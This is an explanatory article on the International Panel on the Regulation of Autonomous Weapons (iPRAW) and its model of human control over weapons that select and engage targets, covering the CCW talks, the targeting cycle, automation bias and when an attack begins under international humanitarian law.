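# The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW) and its work on human control

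## What was iPRAW, and why did it focus on human control?

The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW) was an independent group of experts who advised governments on weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. It began work in March 2017 with money from the German Federal Foreign Office. It addressed the states that discuss such weapons in Geneva under a United Nations treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Those states could not agree on what an autonomous weapon is. They came much closer to agreeing that people should keep control over the use of force, and iPRAW focused on working out what that control would require.

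### The talks in Geneva

The CCW dates from 1980 and entered into force in 1983. Strauß (2020), a former research assistant at the panel, put the treaty's membership at 125 states. Separate protocols regulate particular weapons, such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Most of these protocols only limit how armed forces may use a weapon. Dahlmann and Dickow (2019) point out in *Preventive regulation of autonomous weapon systems* that the protocol on blinding lasers is the treaty's only preventive ban.

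States took up autonomous weapons in the CCW after Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur, opposed them in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. They held three rounds of informal expert talks from 2014 and then set up a formal body, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Its first session, planned for August 2017, was cancelled because of funding problems, according to *Keeping Control* (2017), a briefing by the Dutch peace organisation PAX. The GGE first met that November. Its mandate, reprinted in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (2018), requires it to work by consensus, so a single state can block a result. Earlier talks on cluster munitions and anti-personnel mines also began in the CCW, but states did not reach consensus there, and those willing to ban the weapons concluded treaties elsewhere.

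According to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS finalises report*, the GGE agreed in November 2017 that international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs the conduct of armed conflict, applies fully to all weapons, including future autonomous ones. Under the IHL rule of distinction, attackers must distinguish combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and may aim only at the former. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule on precautions, in Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take constant care to spare civilians, for instance by checking the target and calling off the attack if the situation changes. All of these judgments depend on context, and Dahlmann and Dickow doubt that anyone can translate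 them into rules for a machine.

### Where a machine could take over

Militaries break an attack down into a targeting cycle. In iPRAW's *Focus on Computational Methods in the Context of LAWS* (2017), the panel worked with the US version, which has six steps:

1. Find: search a designated area for targets that meet initial criteria.
2. Fix: identify, locate, classify and prioritise a possible target.
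3. Track: follow it continuously.
4. Target: settle the desired effect and the weapon, review likely civilian damage, the law, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list, and obtain approval.
5. Engage: strike.
6. Assess: review the effects and judge whether a second strike is necessary.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines an autonomous weapon as one "with autonomy in its critical functions", meaning the selection and engagement of targets. Much of the Geneva debate therefore concentrated on the fourth and fifth steps of the targeting cycle. iPRAW accepted the ICRC's view but thought this focus too narrow, because legally important decisions occur throughout the cycle. Ranking possible targets at the "fix" step already involves judging military necessity, and in a city full of civilians that judgment may require a person. At the "assess" step, a soldier who survived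 the first strike may be wounded or trying to surrender. A second strike would then be unlawful, and the panel thought that situation would be very hard to handle with existing software.

The ICRC's definition also covers some weapons already in service. The Federal Academy for Security Policy's *Artificial Intelligence in the Armed Forces* (2018) gives the example of the Israeli Harpy, which circles over an area and attacks radar installations. A treaty with a broad definition of autonomy might outlaw such systems, and Dahlmann and Dickow report that most CCW members, including Germany, reject that outcome. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) observed that the lack of an agreed definition had hampered the talks for years. Asking how much control the human must have was a way to avoid this problem. iPRAW took this approach, using the term "lethal autonomous weapon systems" (LAWS) for weapons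 without sufficient human control over selecting and engaging targets.

In the wider debate, what was missing was called "meaningful human control". Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing for CCW delegates, traced the phrase to two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button in response to a computer's prompt, without understanding the situation, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. These premises left open whether the human should control the technology, the wider situation or each individual attack, how much of the control engineers can program in beforehand, and whether the often limited control in existing weapons sets the standard. Roff and Moyes treated "meaningful"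 as a marker for work that diplomats still had to do, and expected the final line to be a political choice. Some military lawyers reject the question of how much human control is needed, because they hold that the legal test is whether a weapon can select and attack targets in compliance with the law, however much or little a human contributes.

### The panel

iPRAW set out to supply the GGE with expertise on this kind of question. Two institutions organised it at first: the Stiftung Wissenschaft und Politik (SWP), a Berlin research institute that advises the German government and parliament, and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory in the United States. The plan was for seven meetings in Berlin, each of two and a half days, and for an end to the project in late 2018. It lasted longer. SWP was the sole coordinator by April 2020, and iPRAW's *Focus on National Regulations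 on LAWS and Military AI* (2021) gives June 2022 as the new end date.

iPRAW's membership list of November 2017 has 20 names from institutions in 13 countries, including the United States, Russia, China, Israel and South Korea. The members included engineers, lawyers, political scientists, ethicists and military analysts, and five of the 20 worked for the two organising institutions. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which allowed them to use what they heard but not to reveal who had said it. The rule probably helped a researcher at a Chinese military university and a Russian arms-control analyst to talk frankly with American colleagues. Members aimed for consensus in their publications and committed to pointing out major disagreements where necessary, but the rule prevents outsiders from knowing which members compromised on which points.

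iPRAW received German funding, but the panel stated that its findings were not the official position of Germany or any other state, and it had no official function in the GGE. Its organisers also publicly pressed the German government. In 2019 Dahlmann and Dickow, both on SWP's staff, urged the government to define what it meant by "human control", which it had not yet done.

Still, Germany's funding tied the panel's work to the CCW, a forum where Germany was pursuing its own policy. It wanted an international ban on LAWS, and in 2017 it and France had proposed a political declaration there. When iPRAW presented its third report in Geneva in April 2018, the German ambassador, Michael Biontino, closed the event. According to Digital Watch's *The human role in LAWS* (2018), he warned that computational methods depend on the quality of their data and can fail. The panel had made the same argument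 five months earlier. This shows that the panel and the German government were close, but it is far from showing that the Foreign Office steered the findings. Because the panel's meetings were closed, readers have to judge its independence mostly from its own assurances and the breadth of its membership.

The panel's main publications were these:

- *Focus on Technology and Application of Autonomous Weapons* (2017), from August of that year, on what the technology can and cannot do and what a definition of LAWS should contain. It introduced the targeting cycle as the panel's framework.
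- *Focus on Computational Methods in the Context of LAWS* (November 2017), on machine learning and its limits in targeting.
- *Focus on the Human-Machine Relations in LAWS* (2018), which made human control the leading principle, so that an attack reflects the operator's intention and someone is accountable for it.
- *Focus on Ethical Implications for a Regulation of LAWS* (2018), on how ethical considerations such as human dignity bear on human control.
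- *Concluding Report* (2018), with recommendations to the GGE at what was then the planned end of the project.
- *Focus on Human Control* by iPRAW (2019), on what IHL requires of human control, the legal concept of an "attack" and the influence of the operational context.
- *Verifying LAWS Regulation* (2019), a four-page overview of how states might check compliance with a binding treaty.
- *LAWS and Export Control Regimes* (2020), on the gaps in four existing export regimes, above all for software and training data.
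- *A Path towards the Regulation of LAWS* (2020), a short summary of recommended steps within the CCW.
- *Building Blocks for a Regulation of LAWS and Human Control* (2021), an updated outline of a regulation with the human element at its core.
- *Focus on National Regulations on LAWS and Military AI* (August 2021), a comparison of China, Japan, Russia, the United States and Germany with the European Union. It found few national rules that address LAWS directly.

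### The technical case

The November 2017 report gives most of the panel's technical reasons for insisting on human control. iPRAW preferred the term "computational methods" because it thought "artificial intelligence" suggested intention and purpose where there is only logic and statistics.

Its first concern was data. In supervised learning, the technique behind most object recognition, developers give an algorithm many labelled examples, such as images marked "tank" or "bus". The algorithm adjusts a mathematical function until its outputs match the labels. Developers then test the function on separate data without giving it the labels. A good score indicates good performance on similar data but guarantees little about anything else. iPRAW's example was a neural network trained to classify North American birds and then applied to penguins in Antarctica. However large and accurate the training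 set is, it contains nothing like a penguin, so the output is unpredictable. Developers usually "freeze" a system after training so that the same input always produces the same output, but a commander who cannot foresee the inputs still cannot predict the outputs.

This is harder in war than in most civilian uses. Dahlmann and Dickow note that the internet has plenty of already structured civilian data but very little from combat. Developers can generate synthetic data, but it contains only what someone thought to model. iPRAW also expected the training sets to be too large for people to examine effectively, so inspection is not an easy remedy.

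iPRAW also warned that an error at any step can propagate through the rest of the sequence, and that the accumulated failures can be catastrophic and hard to anticipate. For example, if the software classifies a farm lorry as a missile launcher at the "fix" step, the tracking may then be flawless, the damage estimate correct for a launcher in that spot and the strike precise, but the driver is still killed.

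Some simple arithmetic, which is an illustration and not iPRAW's own, gives a sense of scale. If each of the six steps is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all six are right is

0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74

or about 74%. Roughly one run in four contains a mistake somewhere. The result is sensitive to the starting figure: at 99% per step it rises to 94%, and at 99.9% to 99.4%.

In practice, errors may not be independent, because several steps may rely on the same camera or on recognition software trained on the same images. Smoke or a decoy that defeats one step will then tend to defeat the others. If the errors never coincided, all six steps would be right in 70% of runs. If they always coincided, the figure would rise to 95%, but in the remaining 5% every step would fail together, leaving no later step to catch the mistake. Some mistakes are harmless, such as when the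 system loses its target and does not strike.

The panel's remaining worry was about predictability. Commanders need to know roughly what a weapon will do, for operational, legal and ethical reasons, but an enemy who obtains the training data, or learns how the system responds to particular inputs, can use that predictability to deceive it.

One possible answer is to confine the weapon to a limited area and period, an idea known as "boxed autonomy". iPRAW was sceptical because civilians may enter the box or soldiers inside it may surrender. The weapon would have to detect this and react, which the panel thought was beyond the methods available at the time. In a later statement to the GGE, iPRAW added that such limits may help a commander or operator mitigate the problematic effects of autonomous functions within the box but do not make the system itself more predictable.

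iPRAW made this case without running tests or comparing the error rates of machines and people, who also make mistakes in targeting. Dahlmann and Dickow acknowledge that military planners, most clearly in the United States, hope for algorithms that tell soldiers from civilians better than humans do. The 2017 report does not rule this out. Its text includes the word "likely" in the conclusion that computational methods cannot replace human judgement, but a highlighted box beside the same conclusion omits it. Parts of the report are also dated. The panel expected time-critical uses to remain difficult for some time, whereas Sari (2026) describes machine learning systems that process several data streams in real time and recognise targets in more dynamic circumstances. Sari adds that autonomous weapons have so far mostly attacked plainly military objects, such as missiles and aircraft, where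 few civilians were present, and expects a wider range of targets and settings. That would take the weapons into the conditions where unrepresentative data do the most harm. In a statement to the German parliament, Dickow instead concluded from the pace of change that the legal and ethical questions should not be tied to any particular state of the technology.

The technical findings do support the view that human control has to begin when the weapon is designed. If a person sees only a proposed target and an "approve" button at the fifth step, any errors from the first four carry over into that person's decision. The person needs information about the earlier steps and a way to interrupt them, and engineers have to provide both before the weapon reaches the field. iPRAW accordingly recommended that any regulation consider which decisions people may delegate to a machine and how human control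 "can be implemented by design", though its report did not specify the design features. It also wanted commanders to consider in advance what they were committing the system to do, set boundaries for the mission and oversee it while it ran. By April 2018 the panel was pairing control by design with control in use.

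## What did the panel mean by control by design and control in use?

iPRAW set out its model of human control in *Focus on the Human-Machine Relations in LAWS*, which panel members presented in Geneva on 9 April 2018. According to Digital Watch, Marcel Dickow told the audience that keeping control takes two abilities. The operator must understand the situation, including both the environment and the state of the weapon (situational understanding), and must be able to step in appropriately and take back control at any time (options for intervention). Technical features can support these abilities, which is control by design. So can the procedures that people follow when they use the weapon, which is control in use. Together these make four requirements. Most of the examples below come from a statement that iPRAW made to the GGE in 2019.

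| | Control by design | Control in use |
|---|---|---|
| **Situational understanding** | The weapon gives the operator usable information about itself and its surroundings. *Example:* an interface that shows why the system produced a particular result. | The operator follows the environment and the weapon's mode during the operation. *Example:* watching for civilians who enter the area. |
| **Options for intervention** | The weapon gives a person the means to change or stop what it does in time. *Example:* a failure mode that halts the use of force at once and tells the operator what to do. | Someone has the authority and the time to use those means. *Example:* a rule that a person must act to start each attack. |

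The panel held that operators needed to see why the software had reached its result, but it did not expect them to understand the software itself. In the previous section's example, the software mistakes a farm lorry for a missile launcher. A display that reads "launcher, 94%" gives the operator nothing to check. If it also shows the image and marks the long load that triggered the classification, the operator may notice that the load is a stack of irrigation pipes.

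During the operation, the operator has to watch for changes in the environment, such as a soldier surrendering. The operator also has to watch the weapon, to discover a malfunction or a hacking attack before it has catastrophic effects. The amount of understanding this takes can vary even within a single system, depending on what the system is doing.

The panel's most specific demand about intervention was that a weapon's failure modes, meaning what it does when something goes wrong, leave the operator enough time and information to understand the situation at every stage of the targeting cycle. An operator who is suddenly handed a stopped weapon also needs to know what the system requires, so halting alone is not enough. iPRAW usually described a single operator or commander, but it thought the concept of human control could also cover authority shared by several people.

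The four requirements depend on one another. If a bus drives into the target area, for example, a person needs both a view of the bus and a stop button to prevent a strike on it.

### Functions and the range of control

The panel applied these requirements to functions, such as navigating or selecting a target, and avoided calling a whole weapon autonomous. Ian McLeod, who presented the report in Geneva, said that label was confusing because people delegate specific functions to a machine. For example, one drone might fly itself to an area where a person picks every target, while another might need a pilot but pick its own targets. Calling both drones autonomous would obscure who picks the targets, which is the difference that matters for the law.

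Dickow added that, technically, a system has no continuum of autonomy and can only switch between fully automated and manual modes. In their study for SWP the following year, Dahlmann and Dickow noted that the decision to kill and its execution may take place in different parts of a network, in which case no single machine is "the" autonomous weapon. Drawing on human factors research, Schraagen (2024) similarly argues in *Bounded Autonomy* that systems have autonomy only within bounds.

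The panel placed human involvement on a spectrum. At the top, the operator frequently updates their understanding of the situation and must act to initiate the attack. At the bottom, the operator has no immediate understanding of the situation and no immediate option to intervene. Many combinations are possible in between, such as an operator who watches continuously but acts only to stop an attack.

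At the same event, Anja Dahlmann described boxed autonomy, the bottom of the range. People gather the information and set all the safeguards in advance, including limits on time and space. The machine then works alone, and if it detects a problem, it follows a failure mode that its designers defined beforehand. But a weapon that mistakes the lorry for a launcher has not detected a problem, so the failure mode never starts.

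Such limits can reduce harm, but the panel regarded predictability as a technical feature of the system, which they leave unchanged. Suppose, as an illustration, that a weapon wrongly classifies 2% of civilian vehicles as military. With 500 civilian vehicles in the box, the expected number of errors is

0.02 × 500 = 10

and in a smaller box with 50 vehicles it is 1. The commander has cut the expected harm by nine tenths. But the software is exactly as error-prone as before, and the commander still cannot tell which vehicle it will get wrong.

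This depends partly on what "predictable" refers to. Diggelen (2024) argues that control is meaningful only if people have enough mental capacity to exercise it and the system behaves predictably enough in its operational context. A box can help by that measure, because in a stretch of sea without civilian shipping, for example, the software has few chances to mistake a civilian for a target. But the benefit disappears if the commander's knowledge of that stretch of sea is wrong or out of date. Dahlmann and Dickow point out more generally that the assumption that an area is simple can fail when conditions or the enemy's tactics change.

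Others would count boxed autonomy as ordinary human control. Deveraux (2026), who proposes a framework for the US Department of War, argues that humans are always in control of LAWS because they design them, assign their missions and determine when and where to use them. But a landmine also has human designers and a soldier who chose where to bury it, and nobody controls it when someone steps on it a year later. The panel used "control by design" more narrowly, to mean features that let a person understand and intervene. It included boxed autonomy in its range only as the case with the least human control, and had already been sceptical of the idea in 2017.

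### The interceptor and the counterattack

In its 2019 statement, iPRAW compared two imaginary weapons that both select and engage targets without human intervention. One shoots down incoming munitions. The other also fires back at the place the munitions came from.

Interceptors of this kind are already in service. Sari describes the US Navy's Phalanx gun, which searches, detects, evaluates threats, tracks, fires and checks whether it has destroyed the target, without operator input during the engagement. The panel thought people could exercise meaningful control over an interceptor through its design and by continuing to supervise it after switching it on. In the table's terms, the design would include a display of what the system is tracking and a way to hold fire. In use, an operator would watch the display and have the authority to stop the system. The operator does not need to make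 a new legal judgement about every shell, because a shell in flight is plainly a military object and carries nobody.

A counterattack needs more human control than interception. The shells may have come from an army camp or a hospital yard, and the crew may have driven off and left a family next to the firing position. The panel therefore required an understanding of the specific situation at the source of the fire, and a legal judgement before the weapon uses force. This changes every cell of the table. The weapon needs sensors that show the launch site, since tracking the shell only reveals where that site is. Someone competent to judge whether the attack is lawful must study what the sensors show, and the weapon must wait for that person's decision before it fires back. An armed force could still build both functions into one weapon, which would intercept automatically and counterattack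 only on a human command. Dickow's two modes would then apply to each function separately.

A definition of autonomy cannot make this distinction. If it covers every weapon that selects and engages targets without human intervention, it includes the interceptor, which few states would give up. If states narrow it to exclude the interceptor, it may well exclude the counterattack weapon too, because both work in the same way. The panel concluded that attempts to separate automation from autonomy risked becoming "a distraction" and urged the GGE to describe minimum requirements for human control. A post on the ICRC's blog (2021) made a related complaint two years later, listing misunderstandings about the role of a "technical definition" as one of three obstacles to progress in the GGE.

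The same example shows the limits of three popular terms. A human is "in the loop" if the weapon uses force only on a human command, "on the loop" if a person oversees an otherwise automated process, and "off the loop" if no person takes part. An operator who supervises either of the panel's weapons is on the loop, but the panel considered this supervision enough for only one. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) argues that these terms offer some comfort about accountability but have stopped being useful as systems have grown more complex.

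iPRAW did not escape definitions altogether. It defined LAWS as weapons without *sufficient* human control, so a state that wants to counterattack automatically can accept the definition and argue that supervision is sufficient. The gain is that the argument is then about what the operator knows and can do, which governments can examine for a particular weapon and mission.

In Geneva in March 2019, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of scientists and scholars that favours a binding treaty, welcomed the distinction between control by design and control in use. Its statement, delivered by Peter Asaro, also gave both terms stricter meanings (ICRAC, 2019). Control in use covers what the operator *must* do in the targeting cycle under IHL and human rights law. Control by design means that a weapon must be *incapable* of operating without meaningful human control,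 whereas the panel's version calls for features that make control possible, which operators could leave unused. ICRAC also wanted to prohibit any weapon that its users cannot control sufficiently. It wanted a commander or operator to have full awareness of the target area for every attack, which would rule out boxed autonomy.

### Can an operator meet the requirements without being in control?

ICRAC's demands drew on research into how people supervise machines, which its chair, Noel Sharkey, had summarised for the GGE in the same month that the panel presented its model. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018) starts from the psychological distinction between fast, automatic reasoning and slow deliberation. Deliberation takes attention and memory, and stress or time pressure easily disrupts it. People then fall back on automatic reasoning, which leads them to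 suppress doubt, invent causes and intentions, favour what they already believe and ignore missing evidence. An observer may mistake farm workers loading rakes onto a truck for fighters loading rifles, or assume that a man firing a rifle is hostile because they have not seen the wolf among his goats.

When a computer suggests the target, this becomes automation bias: people accept the suggestion and fail to look for evidence against it. Sharkey used the research to grade five levels of control:

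1. A person deliberates about a target before starting the attack. Sharkey considers this ideal.
2. The computer offers a list of targets and a person chooses. This could be acceptable if the person has the time and attention to assess them, though a ranked list tempts people to take the top entry.
3. The computer selects a target and a person approves it. Sharkey rejects this because of automation bias.
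4. The computer selects a target and attacks unless a person vetoes it within a short time. Sharkey rejects this too, because haste makes the bias worse and because the attack goes ahead by default.
5. The computer selects and attacks without human involvement. Sharkey rejects this as well.

The paper's main experimental evidence concerns the third level. The engineer M. L. Cummings tested an interface for supervising and redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendations were wrong, operators working at this level were significantly less accurate. One experiment with one interface cannot show how large the effect would be with other weapons, but it does show that people who can refuse a recommendation do not always use that power well.

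Sharkey's example of a short veto time is the US Army's Patriot missile system, which shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the 2003 Iraq war, killing three airmen. The example applies directly to the panel's easier case because Patriot is an air defence system that intercepts missiles. Supervision of such a system is adequate only if its targets really are munitions. Drone Wars' *Meaning-less Human Control* examines the operator's role in air defence through further cases, including Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner shot down in 1988.

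Sharkey and the panel disagree about the interceptor. With a supervisor, it is at the fourth level at best, which Sharkey calls unacceptable, with no exception for defensive weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) propose "if-then" rules that could reconcile the two positions. Which of Sharkey's levels the law requires would depend on the mission, the place and how the weapon performs its task. Such rules could permit supervision for an interceptor at sea and require deliberation before any counterattack.

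An operator could satisfy all four cells of the table on paper without being in control. For example, one person might supervise 20 drones, each with a clear display and an abort button, and each proposing a target every five minutes on average. The operator would receive four proposals a minute, which leaves 15 seconds for each. Every drone might pass an inspection on its own, but the operator would have no time to deliberate about any target and would probably approve most of them. Roff and Moyes described a similar case, in which a person presses a "fire" button without understanding the situation. The scenario is plausible, as Dahlmann and Dickow expect that, with increasing autonomy, one operator could in theory monitor entire swarms.

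The panel's 2019 statement required enough time and information for situational understanding, so a 15-second decision about an unfamiliar street should fail the test even if the button works. The requirement that an attack reflect the operator's intention also excludes someone who merely passes on the computer's choice. But a log file doesn't show whether an operator gave approval after careful thought or out of habit, and the statement set no minimum time and proposed no way to tell the two apart.

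iPRAW also argued that autonomous functions can improve control. They can give the operator more frequent updates and make it possible to intervene sooner. For the same reason the panel doubted a claim it had heard in the GGE, that more human control could make targeting less precise. It understood precision as a weapon's ability to hit a target that someone has already defined, and asked states for examples in which autonomy improves the *selection* of targets. A missile can land within a metre of its aim point and still destroy the wrong lorry.

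More updates do not automatically improve understanding. Dahlmann and Dickow, who both presented the panel's model in 2018, warned a year later that a flood of data can unsettle decision-makers and delay decisions. Armed forces therefore use software to filter the data. Dahlmann and Dickow doubt that operators keep a significant level of control if they cannot control what the filter removes. Even an accurate, well-designed interface would then show them only the data left after filtering.

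The filtering may also happen well before anyone launches a weapon. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, distinguishes autonomous weapons, which operate when forces carry out a mission, from decision-support systems, which militaries use across several phases of targeting, though it adds that the line can blur in practice. Suppose an analyst relies on one system to nominate a building, a commander approves it from a summary, and an operator can only abort the strike. Each has some control, but it might be that none of them understands the whole decision. The panel remarks that its concept extends to shared authority, but this does not settle how their partial understanding combines. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, a policy brief from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, treats such distributed agency as a foundational problem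 that militaries cannot solve just by improving the interface.

Later work on interfaces supports the panel's emphasis on design but also shows that much depends on how systems are used. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR, 2022) agrees that interfaces are critical, since operators use them to monitor, deactivate or override a system. But it also found that using an interface well depends on training, ergonomics, the setting and the particular difficulties of systems that learn.

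By 2021 iPRAW was giving more attention to these conditions. In its comparison of national rules, iPRAW recommended that states exchange best practices on training operators and commanders. It also argued that testing the reliability and predictability of systems with autonomous functions would require fundamentally different methods from those used for traditional weapons. To answer Sharkey's objection, such tests would have to include the operators as well as the machines. Cummings's experiment suggests that testers could give crews some wrong recommendations under realistic time pressure and count how many they catch.

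## What must a human decide in an attack, and can one standard fit every weapon?

Testing crews with wrong recommendations would show whether an operator can catch a machine's mistake, but not when the law requires the operator's judgement. iPRAW's *Focus on Human Control* (2019) addresses that question by linking human control to the legal concept of an "attack". Anja Dahlmann, who headed the panel, summarised the report's argument in Rio de Janeiro in February 2020. Her summary appears in *Rio Seminar on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, published by FUNAG, the Brazilian foreign ministry's foundation.

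### The last necessary decision

The IHL duty of precaution applies before and during an attack. During the attack, those responsible must do everything feasible to stop an unlawful strike. The panel concluded that weapons with autonomous functions need human control at both stages. An operator must be able to review the legal assessment during the attack and change what the weapon does before it strikes.

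According to the panel, the most relevant moment is the final *necessary* human decision on selecting and engaging a target, which need not be the launch or activation of the weapon. If a drone cannot fire until an operator approves a target mid-flight, that approval is the last necessary decision. If the drone needs no approval, the last necessary decision is whatever the commander decided before launch. Read literally, this means that an operator who can only veto a strike makes no necessary decision, because the strike goes ahead if the operator does nothing.

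Autonomous functions can move the last necessary human decision to a very early stage. This troubled the panel because the commander may choose only a class of targets, such as "rocket launchers in this valley", and never a specific vehicle. The scene may also change before the strike, making the original assessment of civilian harm out of date.

At the same seminar, Elizabeth Minor and Richard Moyes of the British organisation Article 36 showed how crudely a class of targets can be defined. A weapon's sensors look for a "target profile", a set of measurable features that stands in for the intended target. An anti-vehicle mine, for instance, treats any weight above roughly 150 kg as a military vehicle, but many civilian vehicles weigh that much too. The size of the search area also matters. The two submunitions of a BONUS artillery shell search about 32,000 square metres, a square with sides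 of about 180 metres. A commander might reasonably treat a group of tanks in that square as one target. If a weapon searches ten kilometres by ten, about 3,000 times as much ground, the commander can no longer plausibly claim to have chosen a single target.

The ICRC (2026) also warns that the user cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will hit, because environmental inputs and generalised target profiles trigger the strikes.

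### When does an attack begin?

Article 49(1) of the First Additional Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary whether in offence or defence", but does not specify when an attack begins. The panel thought this mattered because distinction and proportionality are legal requirements in the planning phase, but to some extent become a question of feasibility once the attack has begun. The earlier an attack begins, the more of the operation falls under the looser standard of feasibility.

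SIPRI's *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), written with the ICRC, describes two views of when an attack begins. One is that it begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. SIPRI and the ICRC prefer the other view, that it begins when someone activates the weapon, because from then on the weapon endangers everything in its area that fits the target profile, including things its sensors have not yet detected. They cite a 1982 survey by a society of military lawyers, whose members generally felt that there is an attack whenever a mine directly endangers a person.

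For example, a commander might send a loitering weapon, which circles until it finds a target, to destroy rocket launchers in a valley where reconnaissance has found no civilians.

| Time | Event | If the attack begins at activation | If the attack begins at target selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The commander activates the weapon. | The attack begins. The commander must already have assessed the civilian harm. | Planning continues. |
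| 10:25 | Families fleeing the fighting stop at an orchard. | The commander must suspend the attack if this is feasible and the harm would be excessive. | The planning duties still apply in full, so the assessment must include the families. |
| 10:38 | The weapon selects a launcher beside the orchard. | The duty to suspend continues. | The attack begins. |
| 10:40 | The weapon strikes. | The attack on this launcher ends. | The attack on this launcher ends. |

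On the activation reading, the commander's assessment at 10:00 may have been sound. Whether anyone broke the law after 10:25 depends on what was feasible. With a video link and an abort command, the commander could have stopped the strike. Without them, nobody could have intervened, so the legal question is whether the commander should have sent such a weapon to a place where people might arrive within 40 minutes. Under this reading, an armed force could benefit from leaving out the link, because the law does not require what is not feasible.

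The selection reading avoids that reward, but it applies the full planning duties until 10:38, when no person decides anything. The law then requires a judgement that nobody is in a position to make.

The panel's test uses the time of the last necessary human decision rather than either starting time. That decision came at 10:00, 40 minutes before the strike. If the weapon could fire only after an operator approved the launcher at 10:39, the gap would be one minute and the operator could see the families. The panel also held that precautions during an attack remain feasible when the operator understands the situation well enough and has enough options to intervene. Both depend partly on how engineers design the weapon, so design choices help determine what the law can require of a commander.

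It is less clear that existing law obliges states to build weapons this way. McFarland notes that IHL hardly mentions particular means of controlling weapons, so lawyers must infer any limits on autonomy from its general rules. SIPRI (2023) likewise finds it partly unclear or disputed how those rules apply to autonomous weapons. An artillery crew cannot recall a shell either, and nobody thinks shelling unlawful for that reason. But a shell is in the air for only a minute or so, which leaves little time for civilians to enter the target area.

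Some governments treat the delay as legally important. In Rio, the Austrian diplomat Thomas Hajnoczi argued that proportionality requires "an immediate temporal link" between the assessment and the weapon's use. Amanda Wall, a lawyer at the US State Department, opposed "human control" as a standard but partly agreed with Hajnoczi, saying that a strike on an authorised target can become "unintended" if circumstances change significantly after authorisation.

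Sari divides the duty to verify a target into four elements: gathering information, assessing its reliability, characterising the target legally and singling out the individual target. The duty applies to the actual person or object the weapon selects, so approving a class of targets at 10:00 would not be enough. This analysis helps if the weapon misidentifies a farm lorry as a launcher, but it does less to protect families beside a real launcher. The launcher is a lawful target, so the families' safety depends on proportionality and other precautions.

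### Can software carry out the human decision?

One objection to the panel's argument is that a human decision is always present. A 2018 post on the ICRC's blog, which does not represent the organisation's own position, argues much as Deveraux does that "autonomous control is human control". It says the commander chooses between a decision made live and a decision process that people wrote into the software earlier. The post concedes that the commander's decision may become broader and "more policy-like", and that some operations will need a great deal of direct human involvement. On this view, meaningful control consists of whatever measures, human or technical, keep the operation within the law and the commander's intent.

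The post and the panel agree that the decision moves earlier and becomes more general, but not on whether software can make up for that. In the valley, programmers could have set the weapon to hold fire whenever it detected people within 100 metres. If the sensors had worked, this would have saved the families, perhaps more reliably than a tired operator would have.

But proportionality compares civilian harm with military advantage, and a distance in metres measures neither. A commander might lawfully accept a risk to bystanders to stop a launcher that is about to fire on a city, but not to destroy an empty truck. SIPRI and the ICRC note that it is hard to quantify either harm or advantage, or to fix the relation between them. A rule to hold fire whenever civilians are nearby avoids the comparison, but the enemy can then protect launchers by parking them next to civilians.

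Some experts at the workshop behind the 2020 study thought that better technology could eventually overcome these difficulties and reduce the need for user control. Others held that the law requires human judgement about the particular situation, however sophisticated the weapon.

Just Security proposes a compromise in which designers, commanders and operators share control, with operators guiding the weapon, observing it and ending engagements. This describes military practice better than the idea of one person at a trigger. But someone must still make a judgement close to the strike, and SIPRI and the ICRC insist that human involvement at earlier stages cannot replace control at the point of use.

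### Hitting a target and choosing one

Supporters of autonomy also argue that it makes attacks more precise. Wall said in Rio that "smart" weapons have in many ways given states more control over force, and that Aegis and Patriot can hit incoming missiles faster or more accurately than a human gunner. But iPRAW had asked states to show that autonomy improves the choice of target, which faster or more accurate fire does not show.

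Some invented figures show why the distinction matters. Suppose a weapon selects a lawful target 90% of the time and hits what it selects 99% of the time. The share of strikes that hit a lawful target is

0.90 × 0.99 ≈ 0.89

or 89%. Raising the hit rate to 99.9% adds only about one percentage point, while raising correct selection to 95% adds five. Better aim also means that the weapon destroys its wrongly chosen targets more reliably.

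The American speakers did offer examples that concern selection. Wall mentioned weapons that home in on the electromagnetic signals of enemy radar, which civilian objects generally do not emit. This is a fair answer to the panel for one kind of target, though the signal doesn't show who is standing beside the radar. Karl Chang of the US Defense Department described software that searches hours of drone footage for holes where insurgents may have buried bombs. The software helps analysts find things they would otherwise miss, but this is not evidence that a strike improves when nobody has to approve it.

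Wall's more basic complaint was that "human control" confuses a means with an end. An operator who presses a button by reflex when the system recommends it has control in one sense but exercises no judgement. Roff and Moyes had used almost the same case to explain why control must be *meaningful*, so part of this dispute is about words. The rest is about evidence. CNA (2018), a US research organisation that analyses military operations, criticised the widespread belief that human control over the trigger pull is a panacea, and examined data from recent conflicts. Data on civilian deaths could show whether a form of control works, but for a new weapon they exist only after people have died.

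Ethical objections do not depend on such data. One of them concerns human dignity, a theme of iPRAW's 2018 ethics report. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, set out the argument that people attacked by a machine have no human attacker whose shared humanity they could appeal to. This objection applies to soldiers as well as civilians, and more accurate software would not resolve it. It does not apply to an interceptor that destroys a shell, because the target is not a person. The blog post on autonomous control suggests making such concerns a separate requirement for human involvement. The panel instead based a single concept of control on operational, legal and ethical reasons together, which makes it harder to tell which of these reasons counts against a given weapon.

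### Why the panel rejected a single level of control

The panel did not think one level of control could suit every combination of environment, military need and weapon. It wanted a regulation to set general requirements, which states would specify for each case, as they already do with other rules of IHL. It therefore encouraged states to develop and share examples of control by design and control in use in different settings.

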